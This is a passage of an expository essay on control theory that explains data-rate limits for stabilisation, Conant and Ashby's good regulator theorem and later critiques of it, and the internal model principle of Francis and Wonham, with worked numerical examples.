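Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, determined how many distinct symbols are needed when the number is the same at every step. If the plant multiplies deviations by a, the minimum is the whole part of a, plus one. This holds even for noise with no fixed maximum, as long as very large values are rare enough. For systems with several variables, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019)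 gives the usual form of the data-rate theorem, where the necessary rate is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable growth factors. A plant that doubles deviations in one direction and quadruples them in another needs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

Unlike Bode's integral, this limit also applies to nonlinear controllers, with any amount of memory. It is often easy to meet. The X-29's controller needed only about 8.7 bits a second, one for each time an uncorrected deviation in pitch would have doubled. Any flight computer receives far more than that, and the difficulty was in responding quickly enough.

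Timing also matters if the link between sensor and controller is noisy. Shannon defined a link's ordinary capacity for messages that can wait, and Sahai and Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that this capacity does not determine whether the link can stabilise a plant. Coding can make a noisy link reliable by spreading each message over a long time, but the plant's deviation keeps growing in the meantime.

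They also mentioned an exception that resembles the predictable disturbances above. Suppose a plant multiplies deviations by 4, which would normally require 2 bits per step, but the noise is always exactly 1 or −1. Starting from zero, the state after one step is 1 or −1. One bit is enough to distinguish them, so the controller can cancel the effect completely before the next noise arrives. The full rate is necessary only when the noise can take any value within its limits.

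### Information without a model

Each of these results sets a minimum on how strongly a regulator's actions must depend on the disturbance or the state, without restricting how the regulator produces that dependence. The mechanism can be very simple, as in a controller from Sahai and Mitter's paper. At each step, the plant multiplies the deviation x by 1.5 and adds noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The sensor reports only whether x is positive. The controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 otherwise. If x is between 0 and 2, the next value before control is between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1.5 brings it to between −2 and 2. The same reasoning applies to negative values, so if x starts between −2 and 2, it stays there.

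This controller has no memory and makes no predictions. It receives one bit about the state and responds with one of two fixed pushes. Someone who knew the plant chose the size of the pushes, just as someone chose the 1.5 kilowatts for the heated room. The controller that Kostina and colleagues designed for noise with no fixed maximum keeps a running estimate of how large x could be. It occasionally uses a bit to check that x is still within that range, and searches ever larger ranges if it is not. The case that this controller contains a model is stronger because of how it works, not because of the number of bits it receives.

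A model is also no use without information about the system's current state. A controller could contain the exact equation x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) and still fail without a sensor, because an error of 0.001 in its initial estimate of x would grow to more than 1 in ten steps.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains Touchette and Lloyd's theorem in terms of "blind" and "sighted" policies and connects it with the idea that agents model their environment. The theorem supports this idea only if "modeling" means just having mutual information with the environment. In that sense, a metal strip that bends in the heat models the room's temperature. Most people who say a regulator needs a model mean something stronger, such as a part that changes as the plant changes or that can predict what the plant will do. Conant and Ashby set out to prove a stronger claim in 1970, using the same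 elements as Ashby's game.

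## The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby stated their conclusion in their title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Designers of regulators had often built models as an aid, and Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that models were necessary. Their proof supports the weaker claim that, among the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, at least one always gives the same response to the same event.

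### What the theorem assumes

The setting is Ashby's game with probabilities added. S is an event in the system outside the regulator, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome. A table, ψ, gives one outcome for every combination of S and R, so nothing else affects Z. Each event has a fixed probability. The regulator is defined by p(R|S), the probability of each response given each event. Its responses may be random and may depend on S in any way.

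One of the paper's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S represents the movements of the bird and the gun, R represents what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z represents whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby first defined a good regulator as one that always produces an outcome from a set of good ones, in this case a hit. For the theorem, they switched to entropy and counted regulation as successful when H(Z), the uncertainty about the outcome, is as low as possible. They preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

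For a small example, let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the regulator choose R from the same three numbers, and let

Z = S + R mod 3

which is the remainder after dividing S + R by 3. A regulator that always responds with 0 makes Z equal to S, so all log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of uncertainty remain. A regulator that follows the rule R = −S mod 3 answers 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 2 and 1. Z is then always 0, and no uncertainty remains.

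### The lemma and the proof

The proof rests on the lemma that a regulator with the lowest possible H(Z) never lets one event lead to two different outcomes. Suppose the regulator in the example responds correctly when S is 0 or 2 but tosses a coin when S is 1. Heads gives R = 2 and so Z = 0, while tails gives R = 0 and so Z = 1. Over all events, Z is 0 five times in six, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Choosing R = 2 four times in five when S is 1 would reduce this to 0.35 bits, and always choosing it would reduce it to zero.

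The same argument works in general. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in a way that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes in a way that leads to z₂. Shifting a small amount of probability, Δ, from the response that leads to the less likely outcome overall to the other response makes the likelier outcome more probable by Δ and the less likely one less probable by Δ. Nothing else changes. Making two probabilities more unequal like this always lowers the entropy, and if they were equal, a shift in either direction lowers it. The original regulator therefore did not have the lowest possible entropy.

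An optimal regulator may still choose at random among several responses to an event, but by the lemma they all lead to the same outcome. A designer can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing H(Z). Doing this for every event leaves exactly one response to each, so the regulator's behaviour is a mapping from events to responses:

R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby called this the simplest optimal regulator, which completes the proof. To shorten the proof, they also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same probabilities for Z. The example violates that assumption, because R = 1 − S mod 3 makes Z always 1 and does equally well. However, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) shows that the argument works without the assumption.

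If the regulator has a fourth response, 3, with the same effect as 0, it can toss a coin between them when S is 0. Z is still always 0, but R is no longer a function of S. Conant and Ashby conceded that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (a reguland is the thing being regulated), but added that the exceptions "are all unnecessarily complex". In the proof, a regulator is complex only if it chooses at random, so even one with ten thousand gears is simple if it always responds to the same event in the same way. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's title refers to "every" good regulator, but their theorem covers only some.

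*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) claims that the result holds for every optimal regulator whose actions are a function of its inputs, whether or not the regulator is simple. This claim is too strong if the regulator sees more than S. For example, the regulator might see the roll of a die numbered 0 to 5, while S is the remainder after dividing the roll by 3. It could respond to a roll of 0 with 0 and a roll of 3 with 3. Its actions would still be a function of its inputs, and Z could still always be 0, but it would respond to the same event, S = 0, in two different ways. The theorem needs some condition that rules out unnecessary variety in the regulator's responses.

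### When the best response ignores the system

Suppose instead that Z = R, whatever S is. Then there is no uncertainty about Z only if the regulator always gives the same response. The best regulators therefore ignore S, and their responses carry no information about it. For example, a heater in a cellar too deep for the weather to affect can stay on one setting all year.

The theorem still holds here because a constant counts as a function of S. By the paper's definition, the cellar's heater is therefore a model of the weather, but it is equally a model of any other variable, such as the height of the tides.

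In the first example, the best regulator had to carry information about S. This follows from the law of requisite variety, whose condition holds for that table but fails when Z = R. The good regulator theorem does not establish how much information the responses must carry. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem better supports such claims, and *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) extends it from reducing entropy to pursuing a particular goal.

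### From a function to a model

Before choosing a definition of "model", Conant and Ashby considered things that people call models, including a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that keeps only the connections. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else, and they acknowledged that an author might seem able to make almost any title true by adjusting the definitions. For the theorem, they counted R as a model of S if R = h(S) for some mapping h.

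Conant and Ashby described this relation as a type of isomorphism, a word mathematicians normally use for a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* points out that a mapping that sends every event to the same response is not an isomorphism in this sense. It also objects that even if an observer could calculate R from S, it does not follow that the regulator has to work out S before it can respond.

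A regulator can also qualify as a model by merely repeating what it receives. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, thought this made the definition "rather silly" (*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, 2021). For example, a shop that reorders every evening exactly what it sold that day starts each morning with the same stock. Its rule is R = S, where R is the order and S is the day's sales. No rule could make the stock more predictable, but the shop doesn't need to forecast sales or explain its customers' behaviour.

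An ordinary model of a heated room describes how the heater affects the temperature. In the theorem, ψ describes this effect, and the regulator need not contain any of that information. For example, the cause-controlled heater described earlier satisfies the theorem with just an outdoor thermometer and a simple formula.

The best mapping can also depend on which events are common. If all six street temperatures in the earlier table are equally likely, the entropy of the room's temperature is lowest when the heater gives 0.5 kilowatts at a street temperature of 0 degrees. If the street is nearly always at 0, 5 or 10 degrees, the best response to 0 becomes 1.5 kilowatts, because the heater can then hold the room at 15 degrees in all three cases. Conant and Ashby concluded that a system whose probabilities drift needs "a time-varying model". Something has to update the mapping, but the theorem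 doesn't specify whether the regulator or an engineer does this.

Time enters the theorem only through S, which can stand for a whole history of events. This covers regulators with memory. But the proof lets R depend on S in any way, so such a regulator could respond to events that have not yet happened.

Low entropy is also a poor definition of success. A hunter who hits nine pheasants in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each shot. One who fires into the ground every time leaves none, and so is the better regulator by this measure. Conant and Ashby wrote that entropy and the size of errors tend to agree, and that both are zero when the outcome is perfectly constant, but the error is zero only if that constant outcome is the desired one.

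Scoring the outcomes by how good they are solves this problem, but it also makes the theorem nearly self-evident. Selecting the response whose outcome scores highest for each event gives a function of S, and proving this requires no lemma about entropy.

The theorem fits feedback control poorly. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, whereas the theorem's regulator never observes Z. The post's author replied that the setup was a toy model, of interest for the theory of agents but of little use for most practical control. Conant and Ashby had said that their result also covered error-controlled regulators. But a deterministic regulator that observes only S is a function of S by construction, so the theorem adds nothing in that case.

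### Regulators that cannot see everything

In the paper's first diagram, disturbances reach the system and the regulator by separate routes, but the proof lets the regulator respond to S directly. Wentworth objected that these are different problems and that Conant and Ashby moved from one to the other without comment. He found that the proof still holds if the regulator instead observes some data X that is enough to determine S. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated S from X and discarded everything else.

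Usually X is not enough. In the example with Z = S + R mod 3, if the regulator observes only whether S is 0, it can set R = 0 when S is 0 and R = 2 otherwise. Z is then 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so its entropy is 0.92 bits. Using R = 1 instead of R = 2 gives the same entropy, but choosing between them by coin toss raises it to 1.25 bits.

In such cases the regulator's response can depend only on the posterior, the probabilities of the system's states given the data. Wentworth showed that if the aim is to maximise expected score, the simplest optimal regulator gives the same response to any two observations with the same posterior. He was unsure whether this also held for entropy. A regulator can maximise a score separately for each observation, but the entropy of Z depends on all the responses together. In the example, R = 1 is a good response to "not zero" only because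 the response to "zero" also makes Z = 0 possible.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* settled the question. If a regulator chooses at random between two responses to the same observation, the probabilities for Z are a mixture of the probabilities that each response would give. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. Always using one of the two responses must therefore give lower entropy than mixing them, unless both give the same probabilities for Z. The essay stresses that this result concerns a regulator's behaviour, not its structure, so a regulator that calculates probabilities and a printed list of observations and responses can both satisfy it.

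### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth added a delay in order to draw a conclusion about the inside of a regulator. The regulator first receives data X about the system and stores something in a memory, M. It later receives a second input, Y, which specifies its task. It must then choose its response using only M and Y, because X is no longer available.

Suppose a controller protects the water pipes of a house. Each evening its instruments give one of four readings, A, B, C or D, for which the chance of a hard frost is 10, 10, 40 and 80 per cent respectively. At midnight the controller receives the price of electricity and either heats the pipes or doesn't. A hard frost does £100 of damage to unheated pipes and none to heated ones.

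If heating always costs £50, it is worthwhile only after D, when the expected damage is £80. The memory needs two states, one for D and one for everything else. But if heating costs £25 on some nights and £50 on others, then after C the controller should heat only when the price is £25. The memory now needs three states, one for each possible probability of frost: A or B, C, and D. A and B can still share a state because they call for the same action at either price.

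The general proof has the same two halves. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the best response is the same in every task, so a memory that stores as little as possible treats them alike. If they give different posteriors, and there is at least one task in which the best responses differ, the memory has to distinguish them. Otherwise the controller would act in the same way after both and be wrong at least once. Each memory state therefore corresponds to one posterior and each posterior to one memory state. This is an isomorphism in the ordinary sense, which the 1970 theorem did not provide. (Wentworth assumed for simplicity that there is a single best strategy, and argued that the result does not depend on this.)

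This conclusion requires all the conditions. If the controller received the price in the evening, it could decide at once and store one bit, "heat" or "don't heat". A controller with plenty of memory could store the raw readings and do equally well. A controller that only has to be nearly optimal can treat C like A and B. It then loses an average of £15 on each cheap night that follows C, which hardly matters if such nights are rare.

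The variety of tasks matters most, because it determines how detailed the stored model must be. With prices of only £25 and £50, readings that meant a 30 and a 40 per cent chance of frost would share a memory state. The controller would need to separate them only if it sometimes faced a price between £30 and £40. To separate every possible pair of probabilities, it would need a price between each pair.

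The memory also holds quite limited information. It could be three arbitrary marks, with a small table elsewhere that gives the right action for each mark and price. It describes the likely state of the weather, not how frost damages pipes or how heating prevents the damage. If the controller was also unsure how well the pipes were insulated, S could include the insulation, and the memory would have to reflect whatever the readings revealed about it. The memory would then be closer to a model of the plant, but the theorem requires this only if some task depends on the insulation.

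*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that theorems of this kind follow from a known result in probability that the posterior is the smallest summary of data that loses nothing relevant. It also argues that a regulator does not need to model its surroundings, only how much utility its actions will bring. Some learning programs work this way, estimating from experience how good each action is without predicting the action's effects. Wentworth commented that he fully endorsed this view of the original theorem and at least somewhat endorsed it for his own version.

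The objection is strongest for a regulator with one task. If heating always costs £50, the pipe controller can store only whether heating is worthwhile, and nothing about the weather. With many tasks, storing the expected scores is equivalent to storing the posterior, because under Wentworth's fourth condition the scores for all the tasks together identify the posterior. For example, a memory that holds the expected damage without heating (£10, £40 or £80) distinguishes the same cases as one that holds the probability of frost.

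### The slogan in brain science

Conant and Ashby made large claims for their result, which they thought founded a "theoretical neurology". They expected the theory of regulation to supply a standard for brains, just as hydraulics tells engineers what a heart ought to do and lets them measure how efficiently it pumps. They concluded that there was no longer any question that the brain "must" model its environment.

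The proof does not show that the brain must model its environment. It would apply only if the brain were an optimal regulator by the entropy measure, with no unnecessary variety in its responses and full access to S, the system being regulated. Even then, it would show only that the brain's responses were a function of events, which is also true of a collection of fixed reflexes. The brain may well model its environment, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

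The claim nevertheless spread. According to the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the 2000s onward, a living thing stays within a narrow range of states and behaves as if it had a statistical model of whatever affects it. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (2021), a review, presents the principle as a way of spelling out the good regulator theorem, and states the theorem in its strongest form, that a good regulator must be isomorphic with its system. The 1970 proof does not establish that, so any support for the free energy principle has to come from its own mathematics and from data.

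*The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) proposes that one part of the mind builds a model of the world and another part regulates the builder. It cites the theorem and the free energy principle for the idea that effective regulators model what they regulate, and infers that the regulating part must model the building process. But under the theorem alone, the regulating part could be a switch that restarts the builder whenever it stalls.

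Critics of such arguments sometimes accept the slogan too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) considers the argument that a machine that regulates its surroundings well must contain a model, and that containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. It rejects the inference because the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient one for consciousness, and because nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. But it fully accepts that regulation requires internal models, which is more than the proof shows.

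Ruffini (2026) tried to put the claim on a new foundation in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. He wrote that the theorem underpins predictive theories of the brain, although its proof covers only limited settings. He replaced entropy with the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, and defined a regulator as good if switching it on makes the system's output compressible into a shorter program. He then proved that the more a regulator shortens the program, the less probable is any particular pairing of a system and a regulator that share little information. This bound applies to only one pairing at a time. Many different complicated systems might stop producing output when given the same constant signal, and although each such pairing is improbable, the total probability of all of them need not be small. The result therefore does not seem to rule out a regulator that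 ignores its system.

### The slogan in management

Conant and Ashby also wrote the 1970 paper for designers and their sponsors. They imagined someone planning a regulator for the traffic around an airport, who fears that others will judge the preliminary modelling a waste of time. They thought the theorem would relieve this fear and show that the designer should start by building a model. But they also wrote that a model might develop as people improved the regulator. In that case the designer could start by improving the regulator, much as the homeostat reached a working setting by trial and error. The theorem compares finished regulators and does not cover how to produce one.

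Stafford Beer, the British founder of management cybernetics, used the theorem in books of the late 1970s and 1980s to argue that managers need a model of whatever they manage. This is often good advice, because a manager who faces unfamiliar problems at short notice is much like Wentworth's regulator, which has to store information before it receives its task. But Conant and Ashby's theorem does not support the advice, since the shop that reorders what it sold would also satisfy the theorem.

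More recent writers have applied the slogan to groups of people and machines. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a decision-maker can be a collection of humans working with tools, and the paper cites the theorem as the reason it must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. The paper also argues that a good decision must account for its future effects. That may be true, but the 1970 theorem does not address future effects. The wording has also changed. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) attributes to Conant and Ashby the claim that a regulator must "contain a good approximation" of its system. "Contain" suggests a separate part inside the regulator, whereas the original claim was that the regulator's actions, taken as a whole, are the model.

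*Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to the mathematician John Baez's discussion of the theorem, distinguishes whether a regulator has knowledge of a system from whether that knowledge takes the form of a model, two questions that the slogan conflates. An experienced shopkeeper, for example, may know exactly how much of a product to order without being able to explain why customers buy it.

The paper's reputation has survived these objections. The Santa Fe Institute included it in *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, where Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* related it to later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory. People who study the proof closely are usually less enthusiastic. A reader of *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) worried that people cite the theorem because they believe its title and have not checked the argument. *What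 Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the spirit of the paper inspirational but considers its premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

Ruffini pointed to the internal model principle as a precise theorem that requires a controller to contain a model. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the 1970s.

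## The internal model principle

Some controllers remove an error completely and keep doing so when the plant changes a little. According to the internal model principle, a controller can do this only if it uses feedback and contains a part that can generate the same kinds of signals as the disturbances and references it must handle. The principle concerns what is inside a controller, whereas the good regulator theorem concerned a regulator's behaviour. The proof of the principle supports it, under conditions that are easy to overlook.

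### Integral action

Let x be a plant's deviation from the desired value, u the control and d the disturbance, with time in seconds, and let

dx/dt = −x + u + d

Suppose d is a constant push of 10. With no control, x settles at 10. The control rule u = −9x turns the equation into dx/dt = −10x + 10, so x settles at 1. With u = −99x, it settles at 0.1. As in the heated room, a higher gain reduces the error but never removes it.

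Integral action adds a variable, z, that accumulates the deviation over time:

dz/dt = x

u = −9x − 4z

Since z keeps changing until x is zero, the system can come to rest only at x = 0. To stay there, the plant needs u to be −10, so z must be 2.5. When the push begins, x rises to about 0.9 within a third of a second, then falls below 0.1 after about six seconds, while z climbs to 2.5 and stays there. The controller then cancels the whole push even though x is zero, because z stores the amount of control needed.

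Nobody had to tell the controller that the push was 10. If it changes to 6, z moves to 1.5. The designer can also be wrong about the plant. Suppose its natural return to zero becomes twice as fast and its actuator loses half its strength:

dx/dt = −2x + 0.5u + d

The same controller still brings x to zero, with z at 5 and u at −20. The rule u = −9x alone would leave a deviation of about 1.5.

The bather in the shower used integral action, because they turned the tap at a rate proportional to the error. Most industrial controllers also use integral action, usually as part of PID control, which adds together responses to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

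An integrator can also accumulate error that the controller cannot correct. Suppose the actuator can supply at most 8 in either direction while the push is 10. Then x settles at 2 and z grows by 2 every second. If the push ends after a minute, the actuator stays at full strength for more than ten seconds, until z has fallen far enough, and drives x to about −8. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by stopping the integrator while the actuator is at its limit.

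### A disturbance that oscillates

Now let the disturbance be sin 2t, which repeats about every 3.1 seconds. The controller with the integrator leaves x oscillating with an amplitude of 0.1. Without the integrator the amplitude would be about 0.098, so integral action makes the oscillation slightly larger. It cannot hold x at zero, because z and u would then be constant, and a constant u cannot cancel a sine wave.

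The controller needs a part that keeps oscillating at the right frequency when x is zero. Two more variables can do this:

dp/dt = 2q + x

dq/dt = −2p

When x is zero, p traces a sine wave with a frequency of 2 radians per second for ever. Its size and timing depend on the values of p and q at the start, and any deviation in x changes them. The new rule is

u = −9x − 4z − kp

which adds the term k s/(s² + 4) to the controller's transfer function. For any positive k, the loop is stable and x goes to zero. With k = 4, p settles at 0.25 sin 2t, so the term −4p cancels the disturbance exactly.

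In the terms used for Black's amplifier, the integrator gives the loop infinite gain at zero frequency, and the oscillator does the same at a frequency of 2. At other frequencies, the loop gain can stay moderate. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, contrasts this with feedback alone, which needs high loop gain just to make the final error small.

The controller needs a different generator for each kind of signal. If the disturbance grows steadily by 1 every second, the controller with one integrator leaves x at 0.25. A second integrator that accumulates z, with a suitable gain, would remove this error too.

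The generator also has to be accurate. If the disturbance's true frequency is 2.1 while the controller's oscillator stays at 2, then with k = 4 the deviation persists with an amplitude of about 0.044. The amplitude is about 0.005 if the true frequency is 2.01, and about 0.094 if it is 2.5, where the oscillator helps very little.

### The theorem of Francis and Wonham

Francis and Wonham (1975) proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that controllers of a certain class must be built this way. They published another paper on the principle in 1976. Francis was Wonham's PhD student when they developed it, according to the University of Toronto's *University Professor Emeritus Murray Wonham receives the Giorgio Quazza medal* (2020).

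The theorem refers to an exosystem, an imagined system that generates the disturbances and reference signals. For a constant push, the exosystem is one variable that never changes. For sin 2t, it is a pair of variables that obey the equations for p and q with x left out. The controller's designer knows the exosystem's equations but not its starting state, and so knows the sine wave's frequency but not its size or timing.

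The internal model principle states that the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and that the feedback loop must contain what Francis and Wonham called a "suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem. This result assumes that the plant, the controller and the exosystem are all linear with constant coefficients, and that the exosystem's signals do not die away by themselves. It also requires the error to go to exactly zero from every starting state, even after small changes in the plant's parameters, as long as the loop remains stable.

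"Reduplicated" means a controller needs one copy of the model for each variable it regulates. A greenhouse controller that holds both temperature and humidity steady against the same daily cycle needs two daily oscillators, because a single oscillator has only one amplitude and one phase to adjust, and each error needs its own.

Some plants do not allow such regulation. *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for a plant with one control and one regulated variable. Feedback must be able to stabilise the plant. The measured output must reveal any motion that would not die out by itself. The plant must also not block signals at the exosystem's frequencies. A transformer, for example, passes alternating current but blocks steady current, so no constant input can hold its output at a constant voltage. When the three conditions hold,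 an internal model is also sufficient for regulation, as a design by the engineer Edward Davison shows. In this design, the error drives a copy of the exosystem, and a second part of the controller stabilises the whole loop.

### Why the controller needs feedback and a copy

Wonham splits the argument into two steps. Suppose first that the controller uses error feedback, so outside signals reach it only through the error. Once the error stays at zero, the controller receives no outside signal and runs by itself. But the disturbance continues, so the controller must keep producing the input that cancels it.

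The exosystem could have started in any state, so the controller must be able to produce a cancelling input for each one. In the example, a sine wave with an amplitude of 3 requires values of p and q three times as large as a sine wave with an amplitude of 1. Each state of the exosystem therefore has its own matching state in the controller, and the matching states follow one another in the same way. That correspondence is what makes part of the controller a copy. If some feature of the exosystem never affects the regulated variable, the controller needs no copy of that feature. (Wonham's 2018 proof uses only sets and functions, and so also covers machines that move in steps.)

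The second step derives the feedback itself from robustness. Suppose a sensor measures the disturbance directly, and the controller simply opposes it:

u = −d

This is feedforward control, which Conant and Ashby called cause control. It brings x to zero for a disturbance of any shape, such as a constant push or a sine wave. The controller has no memory and contains no generator. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not robust, as with the heater that had a street thermometer when someone left a window ajar. If the actuator delivers a tenth less than the controller commands, a push of 10 leaves x at 1.

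Adding feedback, so that u = −d − 9x, reduces the deviation to about 0.11. The deviation cannot reach zero, because the feedback term is zero when x is zero, and the actuator would then cancel only nine tenths of the disturbance. Cancelling the remaining tenth requires a component that still produces output at zero error, such as an integrator for a constant disturbance or an oscillator for sin 2t. The feedforward term reduces the amount this component must cancel but does not replace it.

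A nonlinear controller has another way out. Let the controller multiply the measured disturbance by an adjustable factor g, and let the deviation adjust that factor:

u = −gd

dg/dt = xd

With the weakened actuator and a push of 10, g climbs from 1 to about 1.11, and x goes to zero. The same rule works for sin 2t without an oscillator. This controller contains an integrator, but the integrator stores a fact about the plant's actuator, and a sensor supplies the shape of the disturbance. The theorem does not cover this controller, because multiplying two signals is not a linear operation.

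Writers sometimes use the name of the principle for something weaker. Lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, consider a controller that can measure the full state of the plant, x, and of the exosystem, w. It follows the rule

u = K(x − Πw) + Γw

where K, Π and Γ are matrices. Πw is the state the plant should be in, Γw is the input that keeps it there, and K corrects deviations. To find Π and Γ, the designer solves an equation that contains the exosystem's equations, and the notes connect the principle with this fact. But the finished controller has no memory and generates nothing by itself. It needs no model of the exosystem as long as it can measure the exosystem's state. Wang and colleagues add that finding these matrices requires full knowledge of the plant.

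### A model of the signals, not of the plant

In the robust case, the controller's internal model describes the outside signals. The integrator, dz/dt = x, would work equally well in controllers for plants as different as a heated room, an electric motor and a chemical tank. But two controllers for the same room need different internal models if one faces a constant heat loss and the other a daily cycle.

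The model also does not describe the causes of the signals. An integrator in the controller of a heated room represents the outside world as a single constant quantity. A cold street, an open window and a failing heater can all lead to the same value of z. That value measures the control the plant requires, which depends on the plant as well as the disturbance. In the example, z settled at 2.5 under a push of 10, and at 5 under the same push when the actuator was weaker.

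Sometimes the plant already contains the generator. A motor's angle is the integral of its speed, so a controller that sets the speed in proportion to the error in angle can bring the shaft exactly to a fixed reference angle without an integrator of its own. But if a constant load slows the motor, the controller needs an integrator to remove the remaining error.

The designer still needs some knowledge of the plant to keep the loop stable, but not much. For a stable plant and a sinusoidal disturbance of known frequency, Wang and colleagues describe designs that require little more than the sign of either the real or the imaginary part of the plant's response at that frequency. From this sign, the designer can tell roughly whether the plant moves in step with a command or against it. In the example, this decides the sign of k, which would have to be negative if the plant responded half a cycle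 late. The controller must also adjust slowly enough. Chen and Simpson-Porco (2023), in *Data-Driven Output Regulation using Single-Gain Tuning Regulators*, revived a design by Davison that requires only samples of the plant's frequency response, much like the measurements for Nyquist's test.

Wonham illustrates the principle with Mark Twain's story about training as a pilot on the Mississippi. Twain's teacher told him that a pilot learns the river's shape so well that he can steer by the shape in his head and ignore the one before his eyes. In Wonham's reading, the river is the reference signal that the boat has to follow, so the pilot's knowledge is of the exosystem, not the boat. The comparison has become popular. In December 2025 the magazine *IEEE Control Systems* published a special issue on the principle, with a picture of the Mississippi on its cover, according to the IEEE Control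 Systems Society's *Publications Content Digest* (2025). But the story leaves out half of the theorem, which is that the controller must also keep measuring its error, while Twain's pilot can steer without looking at the river.

Wonham's informal version of the principle is that "a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals". Here "good" must mean that the error vanishes and does so robustly. A designer who only wants to keep x within 0.05 of zero under the disturbance sin 2t can use the rule u = −99x, which contains no oscillator and leaves an error with an amplitude of about 0.01. The theorem also does not cover the homeostat, whose magnets only had to stay within limits. The principle therefore does not support the general claim that any system that regulates well must contain a model.

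### Nonlinear plants

A linear plant has a property that makes the theorem possible. Suppose x has to follow the reference signal sin 2t, and the plant is

dx/dt = −ax + u

Substituting sin 2t for x shows that the controller has to supply

u = 2 cos 2t + a sin 2t

Changing *a* alters the size and timing of this wave but not its frequency, so one oscillator can produce the right input for every value of *a*.

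Now let the plant be dx/dt = −x³ + u. The required input is 2 cos 2t + sin³ 2t, which equals

u = 2 cos 2t + 0.75 sin 2t − 0.25 sin 6t

The last term has a frequency of 6, which the exosystem never produces. A linear internal model therefore needs a second oscillator at that frequency, as well as a copy of the exosystem's oscillator.

Alberto Isidori and Christopher Byrnes published a general treatment of such problems in 1990. In Texas Tech University's *Memories of Chris*, Isidori recalls a walk on a beach in southern France in 1988, when Byrnes explained to him which mathematical theorem would describe the long-run behaviour of a nonlinear system. It led them to the regulator equations. If the exosystem obeys dw/dt = s(w), the plant obeys dx/dt = f(w, x, u) and the error is h(w, x), the task is to find two functions, π and c, such that

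(∂π/∂w) s(w) = f(w, π(w), c(w))

h(w, π(w)) = 0

The function π gives the state the plant must be in for each state of the exosystem, and c gives the input that keeps the plant there. The first equation requires the plant, under that input, to move as π prescribes, and the second requires the error to be zero. In the example, if w₁ is sin 2t and w₂ is cos 2t, then π is w₁ and c is 2w₂ + w₁³.

If these equations have no solution, no controller can bring the error to zero. If they have one and the controller measures only the error, the controller must be able to generate c(w) by itself. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, describe this as an internal model of the input that holds the error at zero. A copy of the exosystem is enough in the linear case, but in the nonlinear case the required input also reflects the plant's nonlinearity,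 so the internal model is partly a model of the plant.

This makes robustness much harder to achieve. If the plant's term is −ax³ with a unknown, oscillators at 2 and 6 are still enough, since a changes only the sizes and timings of the waves. If the plant also has a small x⁵ term, the required input also contains a frequency of 10. A term in sin x, as in a pendulum, requires infinitely many frequencies (2, 6, 10, 14 and so on), though the wave at 10 already has an amplitude of only about 0.0005.

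In *Adaptive Output Regulation for Multivariable Nonlinear Systems via Hybrid Identification Techniques*, Bin (2019) conjectured that the general nonlinear problem has no robust solution. He and two colleagues later proved that, if the plant can change arbitrarily, no controller with a finite number of state variables can guarantee zero error. The example suggests why, since each new term in the plant may require another oscillator. Bin and his colleagues concluded that zero error is an unrealistic goal for such plants, and that designers should aim for approximate but robust regulation.

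Another option is an internal model with unlimited memory. All the frequencies in the pendulum example belong to waves that repeat about every 3.1 seconds. A controller can store one period of its own output, play it back and use the error to correct it, which in principle lets it produce all of those frequencies at once. Engineers use this method, called repetitive control, for machines that repeat the same motion. It requires an accurate value for the period but no list of frequencies.

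Nonlinear design also involves what Bin and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The stabilising part of the controller has to suit the plant and the internal model together, but the signal that the internal model must generate depends on how the stabilising part responds. If the plant is linear, the designer knows the necessary frequencies in advance and can build the internal model first, but for a nonlinear plant the designer may have to design both parts at the same time.

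### Adjusting the model

The theorem guarantees robustness to changes in the plant but not in the exosystem. A controller whose oscillator runs at frequency 2 can tolerate a weak actuator, but it cannot fully cancel a disturbance at frequency 2.1. An adaptive internal model handles an unknown disturbance frequency by adjusting its own frequency until the error disappears.

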